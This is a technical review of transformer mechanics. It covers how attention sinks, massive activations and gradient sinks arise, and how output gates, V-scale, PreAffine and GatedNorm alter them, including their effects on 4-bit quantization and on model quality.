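Wang ran an experiment of this type with value gates, using three training runs per variant. In models that already had the imaginary token, the norm gate did not improve validation loss at 10 million parameters but reduced it by 0.0084 (standard error 0.0039) at 350 million. The additional benefit of the projection gate rose from 0.0036 to 0.0089. So value gates seem to do more than help heads abstain, at least in the larger models. This result does not carry over directly to output gates, which cannot filter individual tokens.

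Sun and colleagues offer an interpretation close to filtering. They observed that heads with sinks attend mainly to nearby tokens, and suggest that a sink lets these heads ignore distant text. But in the formula for the implicit gate, a sink multiplies the contributions of near and distant tokens by the same factor, so it cannot favour one over the other. It can still absorb attention that would otherwise spread over distant tokens when nothing nearby matches the query, which again lets the head do nothing.

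### Sinks without massive activations

Sun and colleagues changed the normalization of their 7-billion-parameter model to test whether preventing massive activations would also prevent sinks, as it should if sinks require them.

| Normalization | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Peak activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich, with only queries and keys normalized on the input side | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
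| Dynamic Tanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

Sandwich normalization applies a second RMSNorm to a block's output before adding it to the residual stream. With 4,096 dimensions, a single block can then add at most 64 times the learned weight to any entry, which makes it difficult for one block to add thousands. The peak activation fell by 86%, while the sink ratio hardly changed.

On its own, this is weak evidence that sinks can exist without massive activations, because 520 may still be large enough for the mechanism to work. If the other entries of the hidden state were around 1, RMSNorm would turn an entry of 520 into about 63.5, close to the maximum of 64. It would shrink the others to about 0.12, so the normalized vector would still be nearly constant.

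The second sandwich variant lowered the peak to 92. Sun and colleagues take this as confirmation that massive activations arise mainly to influence queries and keys. Another possible reason for the drop is that, without normalization of the whole input, large entries would pass directly into the value matrix and the feed-forward block, where they could do damage. Training would then tend to keep them small, whatever their purpose.

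The clearest evidence comes from a model that replaces RMSNorm with Dynamic Tanh, which squashes each entry separately, so a large entry cannot shrink the others. This model therefore cannot turn a massive activation into a sparse, nearly constant vector. Yet it had the highest sink ratio of the four models and slightly better perplexity than the ordinary one. Sun and colleagues report that the first token still served as the sink through "alternative strategies", which they do not identify. The first token may be distinctive enough without extreme values, since it is the only one that always attends to itself alone. Its key would then only need to point in a direction that aligns with the queries.

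These results also resolve most of the conflict with *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*. Its experiments use already trained models, in which massive activations seem to help maintain the sinks. The normalization experiments show that a model trained under other conditions forms sinks in a different way.

### Massive activations without sinks

Conversely, sinks can become rarer while massive activations remain. When Sun and colleagues excluded the first 1,024 of 4,096 positions from the training loss, the sink ratio fell from 46.0% to 13.0%, but the peak activation rose from 3,818 to 38,470. Perplexity stayed at 10.1. Excluding the first 2,048 positions lowered the ratio to 1.2%, with a peak of 7,193 and a perplexity of 10.6.

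Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks develop mainly to support prediction from short contexts. But they measure the sink ratio on texts of 64 tokens, and these models were not trained to predict tokens at any of those positions. The models might therefore still have sinks at later positions, despite the low ratios. Measuring the ratio on longer texts would settle this. Until then, the experiment is weaker evidence for massive activations without sinks than Dynamic Tanh is for sinks without massive activations.

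The implicit-gate account explains why an output gate makes sinks unnecessary. It explains the reduction in massive activations only if these activations exist solely to support the sinks, and several results are evidence against that. The value gate of Qiu and colleagues greatly reduced massive activations without removing the sink. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that massive activations also shrank while sinks persisted under V-scale, a modification that weakens the training gradients passing through the values. The effect on massive activations therefore needs a separate explanation. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) proposes that an output gate also weakens the gradient that reaches the sink token's value vector, even if the attention weights stay the same.

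## Does the gate also act through the gradients during training?

A sink can have a nearly constant key without activations in the thousands, so Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, looked for another cause of these activations in the backward pass, the part of training that computes gradients. A gradient measures how much the loss would change if a number in the model changed slightly, and training uses gradients to adjust the weights. The length of a hidden state has little effect on a pre-norm block in the forward pass, where the block responds mainly to the state's direction, but it strongly affects the backward pass.

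### How an attention sink concentrates gradients

As in the discussion of value gates, the gradient for the first token's value vector is

∂L/∂v₁ = Σ_i a_i1 ∂L/∂y_i

because a small change in v₁ changes each output y_i by a_i1 times as much. The attention weights that carry the first token's value forward thus also carry the other tokens' gradients back to it. Chen and colleagues call a token where gradients concentrate in this way a gradient sink.

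The size of the sum depends on how closely the gradients align. Suppose 1,000 tokens each give the first token a weight of 0.5, and each sends back a gradient of length 1. If all the gradients point in the same direction, the sum has a length of 500. If their directions are unrelated, their squared lengths add instead, and the sum typically has a length of √(1,000 × 0.5²), or about 16. For an ordinary token that receives a weight of 0.1 from each of ten others, the same calculations give 1 and about 0.3. Chen and colleagues prove bounds for the cases in between, assuming that the gradients at all positions have the same average.

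The median ratio of the gradient at the first token to the average over the next 31 tokens was typically between 10 and 100, measured where the attention block reads its normalized input. This held both in models of up to 1 billion parameters trained for the study and in four pretrained models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The gradients for the pretrained models were computed on new text, so they are not the gradients of the original training. Most of the excess came through the value vectors and a smaller part through the keys. None came through the first token's query, which has no effect because this token can attend only to itself.

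### How a massive activation damps them

To reach the residual stream, these gradients must pass back through RMSNorm. Multiplying a hidden state h by 100 does not change RMSNorm(h), so a change of a given size in h then has only a hundredth of its former effect on the output. The exact formula is

∂L/∂h = (1/r) (I − h hᵀ / (d r²)) (γ ⊙ ∂L/∂n)

where n is RMSNorm(h), r the root mean square of h, d the number of dimensions and γ the learned weights of RMSNorm. The matrix in the middle removes the part of the gradient that points along h and cannot lengthen the rest. With γ_max as the largest magnitude in γ, this gives

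‖∂L/∂h‖ ≤ γ_max ‖∂L/∂n‖ / r

In the earlier LLaMA2-7B example, the massive activation raises r from 0.2 to about 41. This lowers the upper limit on the gradient by a factor of about 200, more than enough to offset a typical gradient sink.

Chen and colleagues found that, in trained models, the attention block amplified gradients most at the first token and RMSNorm also shrank them most there, so the total gradient in the residual stream changed little across the block in most layers. In the feed-forward blocks, amplification was much less concentrated on the first token, which suggests that the excess amplification originates in attention.

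The two formulas show how a massive activation damps gradients, but not why training would produce one, since small gradients do not in themselves lower the loss. One possible reason is that the gradient passing back through RMSNorm is perpendicular to the hidden state h, and a step perpendicular to a vector makes it longer. Large gradients would then lengthen h until its length damped them. This is only a sketch, because training updates the weights and changes the hidden states only indirectly.

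### Weakening the gradients without removing the sink

If massive activations are a response to gradient sinks, they should shrink when something else weakens the gradients. Chen and colleagues tested this with V-scale, which replaces each value vector by

v̂_j = φ_j v_j, with φ_j = ‖v_j‖² / (‖v_j‖² + C)

V-scale multiplies each value vector v_j by sigmoid(ln(‖v_j‖² / C)), so it is a value gate much like Wang's norm gate. Each head learns its own C, which starts at the typical squared length of a value vector. V-scale acts mainly on sink tokens because their value vectors are short. When the squared length is a tenth of C, V-scale reduces the gradient to 26% of its original size along the value vector and to 9% perpendicular to it. When the squared length is ten times C, the gradient stays within about 10% of its original size.

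In a model with 0.3 billion parameters, V-scale reduced the first token's median gradient ratio from 40.3 to 5.6. The attention sinks remained, and in several layers they were slightly stronger. But the first token's hidden-state vector was clearly shorter than in the ordinary model. The largest reduction was in the output of the feed-forward blocks, which V-scale does not scale directly. A model with 1 billion parameters gave similar results.

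V-scale changes the forward pass too, so these runs cannot attribute the reduction to gradients alone. For a control, Chen and colleagues trained another 0.3-billion-parameter model with

v̂_j = stop(v_j) + φ_j v_j − stop(φ_j v_j)

where "stop" tells the training software to treat a term as a constant when it computes gradients. The last two terms cancel, so the value vectors are the same as in ordinary attention, but their gradients shrink as they do under V-scale. Massive activations fell by a similar amount, and substantial sinks remained.

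This control differs from the ordinary model only in how it treats gradients, so the experiment is good evidence that gradients through the values help cause massive activations. It does not prove that the activations arise because they damp those gradients. The same gradients may also train early layers to give the first token a fixed hidden state, from which the value matrix can easily produce a short value vector. Weakening the gradients would also remove that training signal. Chen and colleagues ran the control at only one model size.

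A nearly closed value gate also weakens the gradient, so the result helps explain why Qiu and colleagues' value gate greatly reduced massive activations but left most of the sink in place.

V-scale did not noticeably harm the larger model, whose perplexity on Wikipedia text was 22.83 with it and 22.84 without it. When all tokens shared a single 8-bit scale for each layer's inputs, perplexity rose to 33.6 in the ordinary model but only to 25.5 with V-scale. On a test that asks for one of several facts hidden in a text of 2,048 tokens, accuracy fell from 65.0% to 2.8% in the ordinary model and from 71.6% to 56.0% with V-scale. With a separate scale for each token, both models stayed close to their 16-bit results on most tests.

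### What an output gate does to the same gradient

*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* extends the gradient calculation to output gates. With a gated output ỹ_i = g_i ⊙ y_i, the chain rule adds the gate as a factor:

∂L/∂v₁ = Σ_i a_i1 (g_i ⊙ ∂L/∂ỹ_i)

Let κ_i be the largest entry of g_i, and suppose that none of the gradients ∂L/∂ỹ_i is longer than B. Then

‖∂L/∂v₁‖ ≤ B Σ_i a_i1 κ_i ≤ B Σ_i a_i1

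In the example with 1,000 tokens and weights of 0.5, a head-wise gate of 0.1 lowers the bound from 500B to 50B. The gate can therefore weaken a gradient sink without changing the attention weights. For an element-wise gate, the bound may be loose because one open dimension is enough to bring κ_i close to 1.

The bound compares gradients with and without the gate, holding everything else fixed, but in a trained model other weights can compensate. For example, doubling the output projection doubles the gradients that arrive at the gated output. A uniform reduction would also have little effect under AdamW, which divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. To have much effect, the gate therefore has to reduce the first token's gradient relative to those of other tokens. One would expect this, because tokens for which a head has nothing to contribute tend both to attend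 to the sink and to have nearly closed gates.

To measure the gate's direct effect on the gradients, the researchers used a publicly available Qwen model with 1 billion parameters and element-wise output gates. They saved the attention weights and the gradients at the gated outputs, then recalculated the first token's value gradient with and without the gate factor. The gate greatly reduced this gradient in every layer, by about as much as expected from the average gate strength. The calculation measures the size of the effect, but the reduction follows almost directly from the formula, and the calculation does not test whether the effect prevents massive activations.

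The researchers also trained Pythia models with and without element-wise gates. The smaller pair has 410 million parameters, and its gated version has narrower feed-forward blocks to offset the gate's parameters. In the table, gradient amplification is the length of the first token's value gradient divided by the average length for all other tokens. All figures are averages over layers.

| Model | Output gate | First-token attention | Gradient amplification | Maximum activation |
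|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | No | 8.4% | 25.4 | 320 |
| | Yes | 1.3% | 5.67 | 67.4 |
| Pythia-2.8B | No | 14.7% | 28.2 | – |
| | Yes | 1.1% | 4.29 | – |

In the ungated 410-million-parameter model, all three quantities peaked in layers 17 to 21. The maximum activation grew from 8.7 to 320 over 56 checkpoints, but in the gated model it never exceeded 69.4. The effect was much larger in the Qwen models, where the average maximum was 11,840 without gates and 87 with them.

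These comparisons show that an output gate reduces all three quantities, but they don't show that the reduction in gradients causes the reduction in activations. The gate removes most of the attention sink, which would weaken the gradient sink even if the gate had no direct effect on gradients. In the smaller Pythia model, first-token attention fell by a factor of 6.5 and gradient amplification by a factor of 4.5. In the larger one, the factors were 13 and 6.6. The drop in attention is therefore large enough to explain by itself the drop in gradient amplification.

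A control like the one for V-scale could separate the two effects. The output gate would work normally in the forward pass, but the gradients that flow back to the values would omit the gate factor. If massive activations returned while the sinks stayed weak, the direct effect on gradients would matter. Neither study includes this experiment.

Attention sinks and gradient sinks also do not coincide perfectly, so a token's gradient depends on more than its rank among the attention sinks. Replacing one token in a text with the special token that marks the end of a document usually made the new token the strongest attention sink, wherever it stood. In ungated models, the first token was then no longer the main attention sink, but its gradient amplification was still between 24 and 29, about as high as the inserted token's. Gating reduced the first token's amplification to about 6.

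### The pattern a sink leaves in the attention output

The same study examines whether the gate shrinks a sink's contribution in the forward pass more than it shrinks the rest of the output. A sink at the first token adds a_i1 v₁ to the output of every token i. These contributions are all multiples of v₁, so a matrix with them as its rows has rank one.

*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* looks for such patterns in the matrix

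C = YYᵀ / d

whose entries compare the outputs of each pair of tokens. Each eigenvector of C is a pattern across the tokens, and its eigenvalue measures how much of the output follows that pattern. Random matrix theory provides a baseline. If Y contained only independent random numbers with a variance of 1, nearly all the eigenvalues would lie within a band described by the Marchenko–Pastur law. For T tokens, its upper edge is at (1 + √(T/d))². With 512 tokens and 2,048 dimensions, the edge is at 2.25.

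An eigenvalue clearly above the edge, called a spike, indicates a pattern that noise would not produce. A rank-one pattern in noise creates a separate spike only if its strength exceeds √(T/d), which is 0.5 in this example. Mathematicians call the change at this threshold the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché (BBP) transition.

The study proves that no learned output gate can increase the total strength of a rank-one pattern, because the gate's values lie between 0 and 1. But the result also holds for patterns unrelated to sinks, so it does not explain why a gate would suppress sinks in particular.

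Another theorem gives the conditions under which the spike disappears, but it holds only for an idealized gate that keeps some tokens unchanged and discards the others, independently of the noise. A learned gate shrinks the noise together with the pattern. If it multiplied every entry by 0.1, for example, the spike would stand out from the noise as clearly as before.

Measurements on the gated Qwen model therefore matter more than this theorem. After gating, less of the output lay in patterns above the edge, and the strongest pattern was less closely aligned with the sinks. How selective the gate appears depends on the measure. In raw strength, it shrank the patterns most and least aligned with the sinks about equally, keeping 4.7% and 4.4%. With each dimension standardized, it kept 74.0% for the most aligned patterns and 94.5% for the least aligned. Replacing all of a token's gate values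 with their average nearly removed this difference (95.7% against 99.0%). This fits the earlier finding that one gate value for the whole layer removes only part of the sink.

Another control suggests that this forward effect is not the main reason gates reduce massive activations. When the researchers randomly reassigned value vectors among tokens, the alignment between the strongest pattern in the ungated model and the sinks rose from 0.062 to 0.196, probably because the sinks received longer value vectors than their own. Real sinks have short value vectors, which already keep their contribution small, so a gate has little left to suppress.

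### How massive activations grow during training

The formula for RMSNorm explains why a hidden state would be large, but it sets no upper limit. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* investigates what stops the growth. Its main experiments use a 51-million-parameter model trained for 40,000 steps. Nearly all the large entries at the sink token grew and then declined. In the fifth layer, the largest entry peaked after about 20,000 steps. Its ratio to the median kept rising after that because the median fell faster, so a study that tracks only this ratio would miss the decline.

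Which dimensions hold massive activations depends on chance. Three versions of Pythia-410M, trained with different random seeds, had no dimension in common among their three largest. Within a single run, the dimensions were set early, and the activations then became more concentrated in them. The three largest dimensions made up 55% of the sink token's squared length after 16,000 steps and 99% after 143,000.

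Training also seems to regulate the overall size of the sink token's hidden state, as the gradient account predicts. In one run of the small model, the researchers doubled the largest entry. In another, they enlarged the 16 largest entries until the root mean square had risen by the same amount. After 300 more training steps, 73% of the excess had disappeared in the first run and 71% in the second. When they set the largest entry to zero, training rebuilt it.

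A more direct test of the damping formula is less informative because it hardly distinguishes the predicted change in the gradient from no change. The researchers removed large entries one at a time and found that the gradient multiplied by the root mean square stayed nearly constant, between 0.89 and 0.95. But removing the largest entry changed the root mean square by only about 5%, less than the spread of these products.

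### The role of weight decay

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* attributes the end of the growth phase to weight decay. From a checkpoint near the peak, the researchers continued training with and without weight decay, using the same data in the same order. The median activation kept rising without weight decay, but with it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% when the learning rate declined as usual. This is a controlled test of cause only for the median, since the largest activation levelled off at a constant learning rate and did not clearly fall.

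For the peak of the largest activation, the study proposes a balance between growth and decay. If m is the size of the activation, weight decay pulls it down in proportion to λm, where λ is the decay coefficient. If the push from training weakens as c/m, with a constant c, growth stops when

c/m = λm, which gives m = √(c/λ)

Quadrupling the weight decay λ should therefore halve the peak. In runs with λ between 0.05 and 0.4, the peak roughly followed this rule, and it came earlier when λ was larger. But the researchers chose the form c/m to match this result, so the match is not independent evidence for that form. The balance also does not describe the later decline, when the activation shrank even though the weights that produce it kept growing.

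In Pythia-410M, the raw gradients on the relevant weights were about a hundred times too weak to offset weight decay. AdamW divides gradients by their recent size, which made them strong enough. A gate's effect on massive activations may therefore also depend on the optimizer.

In the 7-billion-parameter experiments of Sun and colleagues, the peak rose from 3,818 to 12,275 without weight decay, which is consistent with the idea that weight decay limits massive activations. In the balance equation, the peak has no finite limit when λ is zero, so its size would depend on the length of training. When they kept weight decay and trained for twice as long, the peak fell to 1,848, as expected if activations decline late in training. Each result comes from a single run, so the agreement is suggestive at most.

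Larger activations did not lead to stronger sinks or better predictions. The run without weight decay had fewer sinks than the ordinary model and higher perplexity (10.4 versus 10.1). In the longer run, the activations shrank but the sink ratio rose from 46.0% to 63.3%. Sun and colleagues did not measure gradients, so it is unknown whether gradient sinks changed along with the activations. If the balance equation is right, an output gate would lower c by weakening the push, while weight decay acts through λ. None of these studies varied the gate and weight decay together.

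## Which outliers remain after gating?

An output gate removes most of the attention sink and shrinks massive activations, but it leaves residual sinks, which are dimensions of the residual stream that are unusually large for most tokens. In January 2026, Qiu and colleagues examined Qwen3-Next, a published model with output gates. Its attention sinks were weaker than those of the other models they studied, and its largest activation was only 38.5, but dimension 1572 was still consistently larger than all the others.

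Other ways of weakening attention sinks also leave residual sinks. OpenAI's gpt-oss, which has learned sink terms in the softmax, had neither attention sinks nor massive activations at real tokens, but it still had residual sinks. A model that used linear attention instead of softmax attention also had them. Linear attention condenses the preceding text into a fixed-size matrix, so it has no attention weights that must add up to one. Residual sinks therefore seem to have a cause outside the softmax.

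### How large the remaining outliers are

In a dense model with 2 billion parameters, trained on 120 billion tokens, the output gate lowered the peak activation only from about 6,000 to 2,800. Qiu and colleagues (2025) reported a proportionally larger fall, from 1,053 to 94, but they averaged the maximums of all layers, whereas 6,000 and 2,800 are the largest values anywhere in the network. If a 28-layer model had a maximum of 2,800 in its last layer and 60 in every other layer, the average would be only 158. Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026) report in *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* that large values do tend to accumulate in late layers, especially the last four.

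The measure can't be the whole explanation, because Sun and colleagues also reported peaks and found a drop from 3,818 to 202 in their 7-billion-parameter model. Differences in training probably matter as well. The 2025 experiment used a mixture-of-experts model, 400 billion tokens and a maximum learning rate of 0.002. The 2026 experiment used a dense model and a learning rate of 0.0043, and higher learning rates led to larger peaks in Sun and colleagues' experiments. The time of measurement also matters, since the ordinary 2-billion-parameter model had activations above 40,000 during training, nearly seven times its final peak.

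The value of 38.5 for Qwen3-Next is even harder to compare. It may not be a true peak, because the accompanying plots show hidden states averaged over all layers. A 24.6-billion-parameter model that Qiu and colleagues based on Qwen3-Next, also with output gates, had a peak of 1,960. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* lists the lack of standardized evaluations as a limitation of gated attention, since it makes variants difficult to compare.

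### Small spikes at sink tokens

Massive activations can also remain in weaker form after gating. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies hybrid models, which combine many linear-attention layers with a few softmax layers. In these models, the first token's activations rise sharply just before a softmax layer and fall after it. Adding an element-wise output gate to the only softmax layer of a 340-million-parameter model made this spike much smaller, but a weak spike remained and grew more visible as training continued.

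Linear-attention layers often have output gates too. In a model with 23 linear-attention layers and one softmax layer, removing the gates from all 23 made the spike only moderately larger. This fits the idea that massive activations mainly serve softmax attention.

Qwen3.5, a family of hybrid models with up to 397 billion parameters, has element-wise output gates in its softmax layers. Su and colleagues measured the largest entry of the main sink token in the layers between softmax layers. It averaged 14 to 24, depending on the model, compared with 1.7 to 5.7 for two other tokens. In the Nemotron-H models, which use ordinary softmax attention, the sink token's largest entry was 245 to 413, compared with 17 to 131 for the other tokens.

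The Qwen3.5 values are too small to count as massive activations by the usual criterion, which requires a magnitude above 100. But the sink token stands out from the other tokens by a similar factor in both families, 4 to 12 in Qwen3.5 and 3 to 15 in Nemotron-H. The two families differ in much more than the gate, so this comparison does not measure the gate's effect. It does mean that a low maximum is not enough to conclude that the first token has become ordinary.

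### Outlier-driven rescaling

Qiu and colleagues explain residual sinks by their effect on RMSNorm. Suppose a hidden state has 4,096 entries, one equal to 640 and the rest equal to 1. Its root mean square is about 10, so normalization shrinks the ordinary entries to about 0.1 and the outlier to about 64. RMSNorm then multiplies each dimension by its learned weight. This weight is close to 1 for most dimensions, but it can be as low as 0.006 for a dimension with a residual sink, which would shrink the outlier to about 0.38.

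If the outlier were 1,280, the ordinary entries would shrink to 0.05, while the outlier itself would still end up at about 0.38. Its size thus controls how strongly all the other dimensions enter the next block, although it contributes little to that block directly. Qiu and colleagues call this "outlier-driven rescaling". They also prove a general bound:

RMS(output) ≤ γ_max √(1 − r² + ε²r²)

Here γ_max is the largest RMSNorm weight, r is the size of the outlier divided by the vector's norm, and ε is the outlier's weight relative to γ_max. In the example, r is 0.995, so the bound is about 0.1 γ_max. The bound falls as the outlier grows.

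An attention sink rescales a head's output in a similar way, and an output gate can take over that function. But a residual sink scales the normalized inputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks, which the gate does not do.

The small RMSNorm weights fit this account but do not prove it, because a model would need to suppress a very large dimension after normalization whatever the reason for its size. If the rescaling were the same for every token, the RMSNorm weights could also do it without an outlier. Qiu and colleagues say they do not investigate why models need the rescaling.

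One possible reason is that RMSNorm normally discards the overall size of a hidden state. If the outlier in the example stays at 640 while the ordinary entries double from 1 to 2, their normalized values rise from 0.1 to nearly 0.2. A residual sink of constant size would therefore preserve information about the size of the ordinary entries.

### PreAffine and GatedNorm

If models use residual sinks for rescaling, another means of rescaling should make them smaller. Qiu and colleagues tested two. PreAffine multiplies the hidden state x by a learned vector λ before normalization:

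RMSNorm(λ ⊙ x)

The vector λ is the same for every token, and a large entry in it lets a moderate activation have the effect of an outlier. In one trained model, the largest entry was 7.19, so an activation of 89 in that dimension would count as much in the normalization as one of 640. The RMSNorm weight for the same dimension was 0.06, which again suppressed the outlier after normalization. PreAffine therefore moves the outlier out of the residual stream and into the normalization step.

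GatedNorm adds a gate after normalization. With y = RMSNorm(x), written as a column, it computes

y′ = y ⊙ sigmoid(W_up SiLU(W_down y))

W_down reduces y to 16 numbers, and W_up turns these into one gate value for each dimension. In the 2-billion-parameter model, this adds 3.7 million parameters, or about 0.2% of the total (the paper gives 2%, apparently by mistake). Qiu and colleagues made the feed-forward blocks slightly narrower to compensate. They report about 5% more running time for this model and less than 3% for larger mixture-of-experts models.

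They combined both methods with output gates and with two types of feed-forward block, SwiGLU and the older GLU, which uses a sigmoid instead of SiLU. The sigmoid never exceeds 1, which limits the outliers the block can produce.

| Model | Peak with SwiGLU | Loss with SwiGLU | Peak with GLU | Loss with GLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 6,000 | 1.964 | 1,300 | 1.975 |
| Output gate | 2,800 | 1.957 | 800 | 1.955 |
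| Output gate and PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 | 150 | 1.952 |
| Output gate and GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 | 280 | 1.948 |

With SwiGLU, PreAffine lowers the gated model's peak activation by 77% and GatedNorm by 85%, and both slightly improve the loss. Clipping large activations makes the loss worse. GatedNorm also lowers the peak in a linear-attention model, whose attention has no softmax, from 510 to 110.

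The learned RMSNorm weights support the same conclusion. In the 24.6-billion-parameter model with output gates alone, the smallest weight was 0.004, in the dimension that held the residual sink. With GatedNorm, the weight furthest from 1 was 0.73, so it was apparently no longer necessary to suppress any dimension after normalization.

Qiu and colleagues also tried a version of GatedNorm with a single gate value per token. It reduced residual sinks about as much as the element-wise version, but its loss was close to that of the model without GatedNorm. An outlier shrinks all other dimensions by the same factor, so a single value is enough for outlier-driven rescaling. The reduction in sinks therefore supports their explanation of the outliers. The lower loss of the element-wise version must come from something else, probably its ability to scale each dimension separately.

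The GLU results suggest that part of SwiGLU's advantage comes from its ability to produce outliers. With ordinary attention, GLU's loss is 0.011 higher than SwiGLU's. With an output gate alone, it is 0.002 lower, and it stays 0.002 to 0.003 lower when PreAffine or GatedNorm is added. These differences are too small to establish that GLU is better, since there is only one result per setting, but the disappearance of the 0.011 gap is more convincing.

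Smaller activations alone do not improve a model. Su and colleagues trained a hybrid model with smooth limits on both factors in the feed-forward blocks. The first token's peak fell only from 261 to 241, and average accuracy on ten tasks dropped from 49.4% to 44.8%, mostly because of worse retrieval results. They compared only one pair of training runs.

### Gated models in 4 bits

The remaining outliers matter most for 4-bit formats. In Nvidia's NVFP4 format, each block of 16 neighbouring numbers shares a scale that maps the largest to 6. The other magnitudes available are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 and 4. If the largest number in a block is 60, the smallest nonzero magnitude the block can represent is 5, and anything below 2.5 rounds to zero. An outlier can therefore make the other 15 numbers in its block less precise, but it doesn't affect the rest of the vector.

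Qiu and colleagues tested this format on 24.6-billion-parameter hybrid models with output gates, all trained on 500 billion tokens. The table shows average scores on 11 benchmarks. SmoothQuant scales down large activation dimensions and scales up the corresponding weights.

| Added to the output gate | 16-bit | W4A4 | W4A4 with SmoothQuant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.71 | 50.89 | 51.23 |
| PreAffine | 52.99 | 49.84 | 50.23 |
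| GatedNorm | 54.79 | 53.43 | 53.56 |

When quantized with SmoothQuant, the model with only output gates loses 1.5 points and the one with GatedNorm loses 1.2. GatedNorm leads by 2.3 points after quantization, but it already led by 2.1 in 16 bits, so the robustness it adds is small on average. The benefit is larger on MGSM, a set of math word problems in many languages, where GatedNorm reduces the loss from 6.7 points to 3.7.

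PreAffine made quantization worse, although it halved the peak in the residual stream from 1,960 to 988. W4A4 rounds the inputs of matrix multiplications, which in most cases have already passed through RMSNorm, so the peak in the residual stream doesn't reliably predict the damage. These models have 2,048 dimensions, which limits a normalized entry to about 45. The weight of 0.004 in the model without PreAffine would reduce an entry of that size to 0.18, while the weight of 0.06 found with PreAffine would reduce it only to 2.7, which may be why PreAffine performed worse.

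These results do not show how much the output gate itself helps at 4 bits, because there was no ungated model for comparison. The 2023 experiments included ungated models, but they were much smaller and used at least 6 bits.

A larger hybrid model also performed well after 4-bit quantization. *Why Gated DeltaNet Survives 4-Bit Quantization* (Kozyrev and Maiboroda, 2026) converted all 496 linear layers of Qwen3.8-27B to 4-bit weights and activations (W4A4). Three quarters of the model's attention layers use Gated DeltaNet, a type of linear attention with an output gate. The average score on five benchmarks fell from 85.62 to 85.10, which is within the variation between runs. The loss was clearer in perplexity, which rose from 6.95 to 7.67 on texts of about 4,000 tokens and from 10.35 to 10.84 on texts of about 32,000.

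In the inputs of a typical Gated DeltaNet layer in this model, the largest value was 63.5 times the root mean square, and some dimensions were about 100 times as large as the median dimension. Rounding the activations to 4 bits still caused a relative error of only 7.5% to 9.2% in every type of layer. Kozyrev and Maiboroda attribute this to the block scales, which limit an outlier's effect to neighbouring values.

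The relative error can be low even when small values are damaged. In a block with one entry of 60 and fifteen entries of 1, all fifteen would round to zero, but the relative error (the length of the error divided by the length of the original block) would be only 6.4%. The benchmark scores are therefore better evidence that the model tolerates its outliers. The result does not show whether gates contribute to this tolerance, because there is no ungated counterpart here either.

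Training in 4 bits is harder because outliers change as the model learns. Dong and colleagues found that large values first moved between dimensions and later settled in a few fixed ones, which they call "hot channels". Their method tracks and corrects for rounding errors in these channels. Together with higher precision for some sensitive operations, it reduced the gap in loss between 4-bit and 16-bit training from 0.94% to 0.58%. They tested it on a 1.3-billion-parameter linear-attention model trained on 60 billion tokens.

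In that model, the main source of outliers was the gates that control how much of the earlier text a layer forgets. Forgetting nearly everything required inputs of about −120 before the sigmoid. An output gate needs an input of only −4.6 to reduce a head's output to 1%.

Output gates can still be sensitive to rounding errors. When Kozyrev and Maiboroda quantized only the matrix that computes the output gate in Gated DeltaNet, the layer's output changed by 9.9%, almost as much as when they quantized the matrix for queries, keys and values (10.4%). Quantizing either of the two matrices that control forgetting and writing changed the output by less than 3%. Errors in an output gate multiply the layer's result directly, so later steps in the layer can do little to reduce them.

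## Do the gains in quality hold up outside the first large study?

In the mixture-of-experts model of Qiu and colleagues, the output gate lowered perplexity by 0.265, but it also made the model larger. They repeated the test with dense models of 1.7 billion parameters and narrowed the feed-forward blocks of the gated versions to keep the parameter count equal. The gain in perplexity was much smaller. After 3.5 trillion training tokens, perplexity was 6.130 with the gate and 6.180 without it. The MMLU score was 59.61 with the gate and 59.10 without it.

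Perplexities from different models and texts are hard to compare, but differences in loss are easier. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the gate lowered the dense model's loss by

ln(6.180 / 6.130) ≈ 0.008

The same calculation gives 0.045 for the mixture-of-experts model. Both figures are approximate because the perplexities are averages over several kinds of text.

### Dense models of equal size

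Qiu and colleagues trained dense models with 28 and 48 layers on different amounts of text. The table compares gated and ordinary models trained at the same learning rate. HumanEval tests programming.

| Layers | Training tokens | Gate | Perplexity | Reduction in loss | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 400 billion | None | 7.499 | – | 50.21 | 27.82 | 28.66 |
| | | Element-wise | 7.404 | 0.013 | 51.15 | 28.28 | 29.27 |
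| 28 | 3.5 trillion | None | 6.180 | – | 59.10 | 69.07 | 34.15 |
| | | Element-wise | 6.130 | 0.008 | 59.61 | 70.20 | 37.80 |
| 48 | 400 billion | None | 7.421 | – | 52.04 | 32.98 | 28.05 |
| | | Element-wise | 7.288 | 0.018 | 52.44 | 32.37 | 31.71 |
| | | Head-wise | 7.370 | 0.007 | 53.83 | 34.12 | 31.10 |
| 48 | 1 trillion | None | 7.363 | – | 54.44 | 32.22 | 29.88 |
| | | Element-wise | 7.101 | 0.036 | 55.70 | 36.69 | 34.15 |

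The gate lowered perplexity in all four settings. Most of these runs used training configurations that the team had optimized for the ordinary model, so any resulting bias should favour that model.

Extra parameters explain only part of the larger gain in the mixture-of-experts model. Adding 16 query heads to that model, with as many parameters as the gate, lowered the loss by 0.012, about a quarter of the gate's reduction. The remaining 0.033 is larger than the reduction in three of the four dense settings, so the type of model or the way it was trained must matter too.

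The exception is the 48-layer model trained on 1 trillion tokens, where the gate lowered the loss by 0.036. The ordinary model did surprisingly badly in this setting. It had 2.5 times as much training text as the 48-layer model in the rows above, yet its perplexity was only slightly lower (7.363 against 7.421). It was trained with a higher learning rate and batches four times as large, which left about 60,000 training steps instead of 95,000. These settings seem to have suited the ordinary model poorly, so the gate's lead may come partly from making training more stable.

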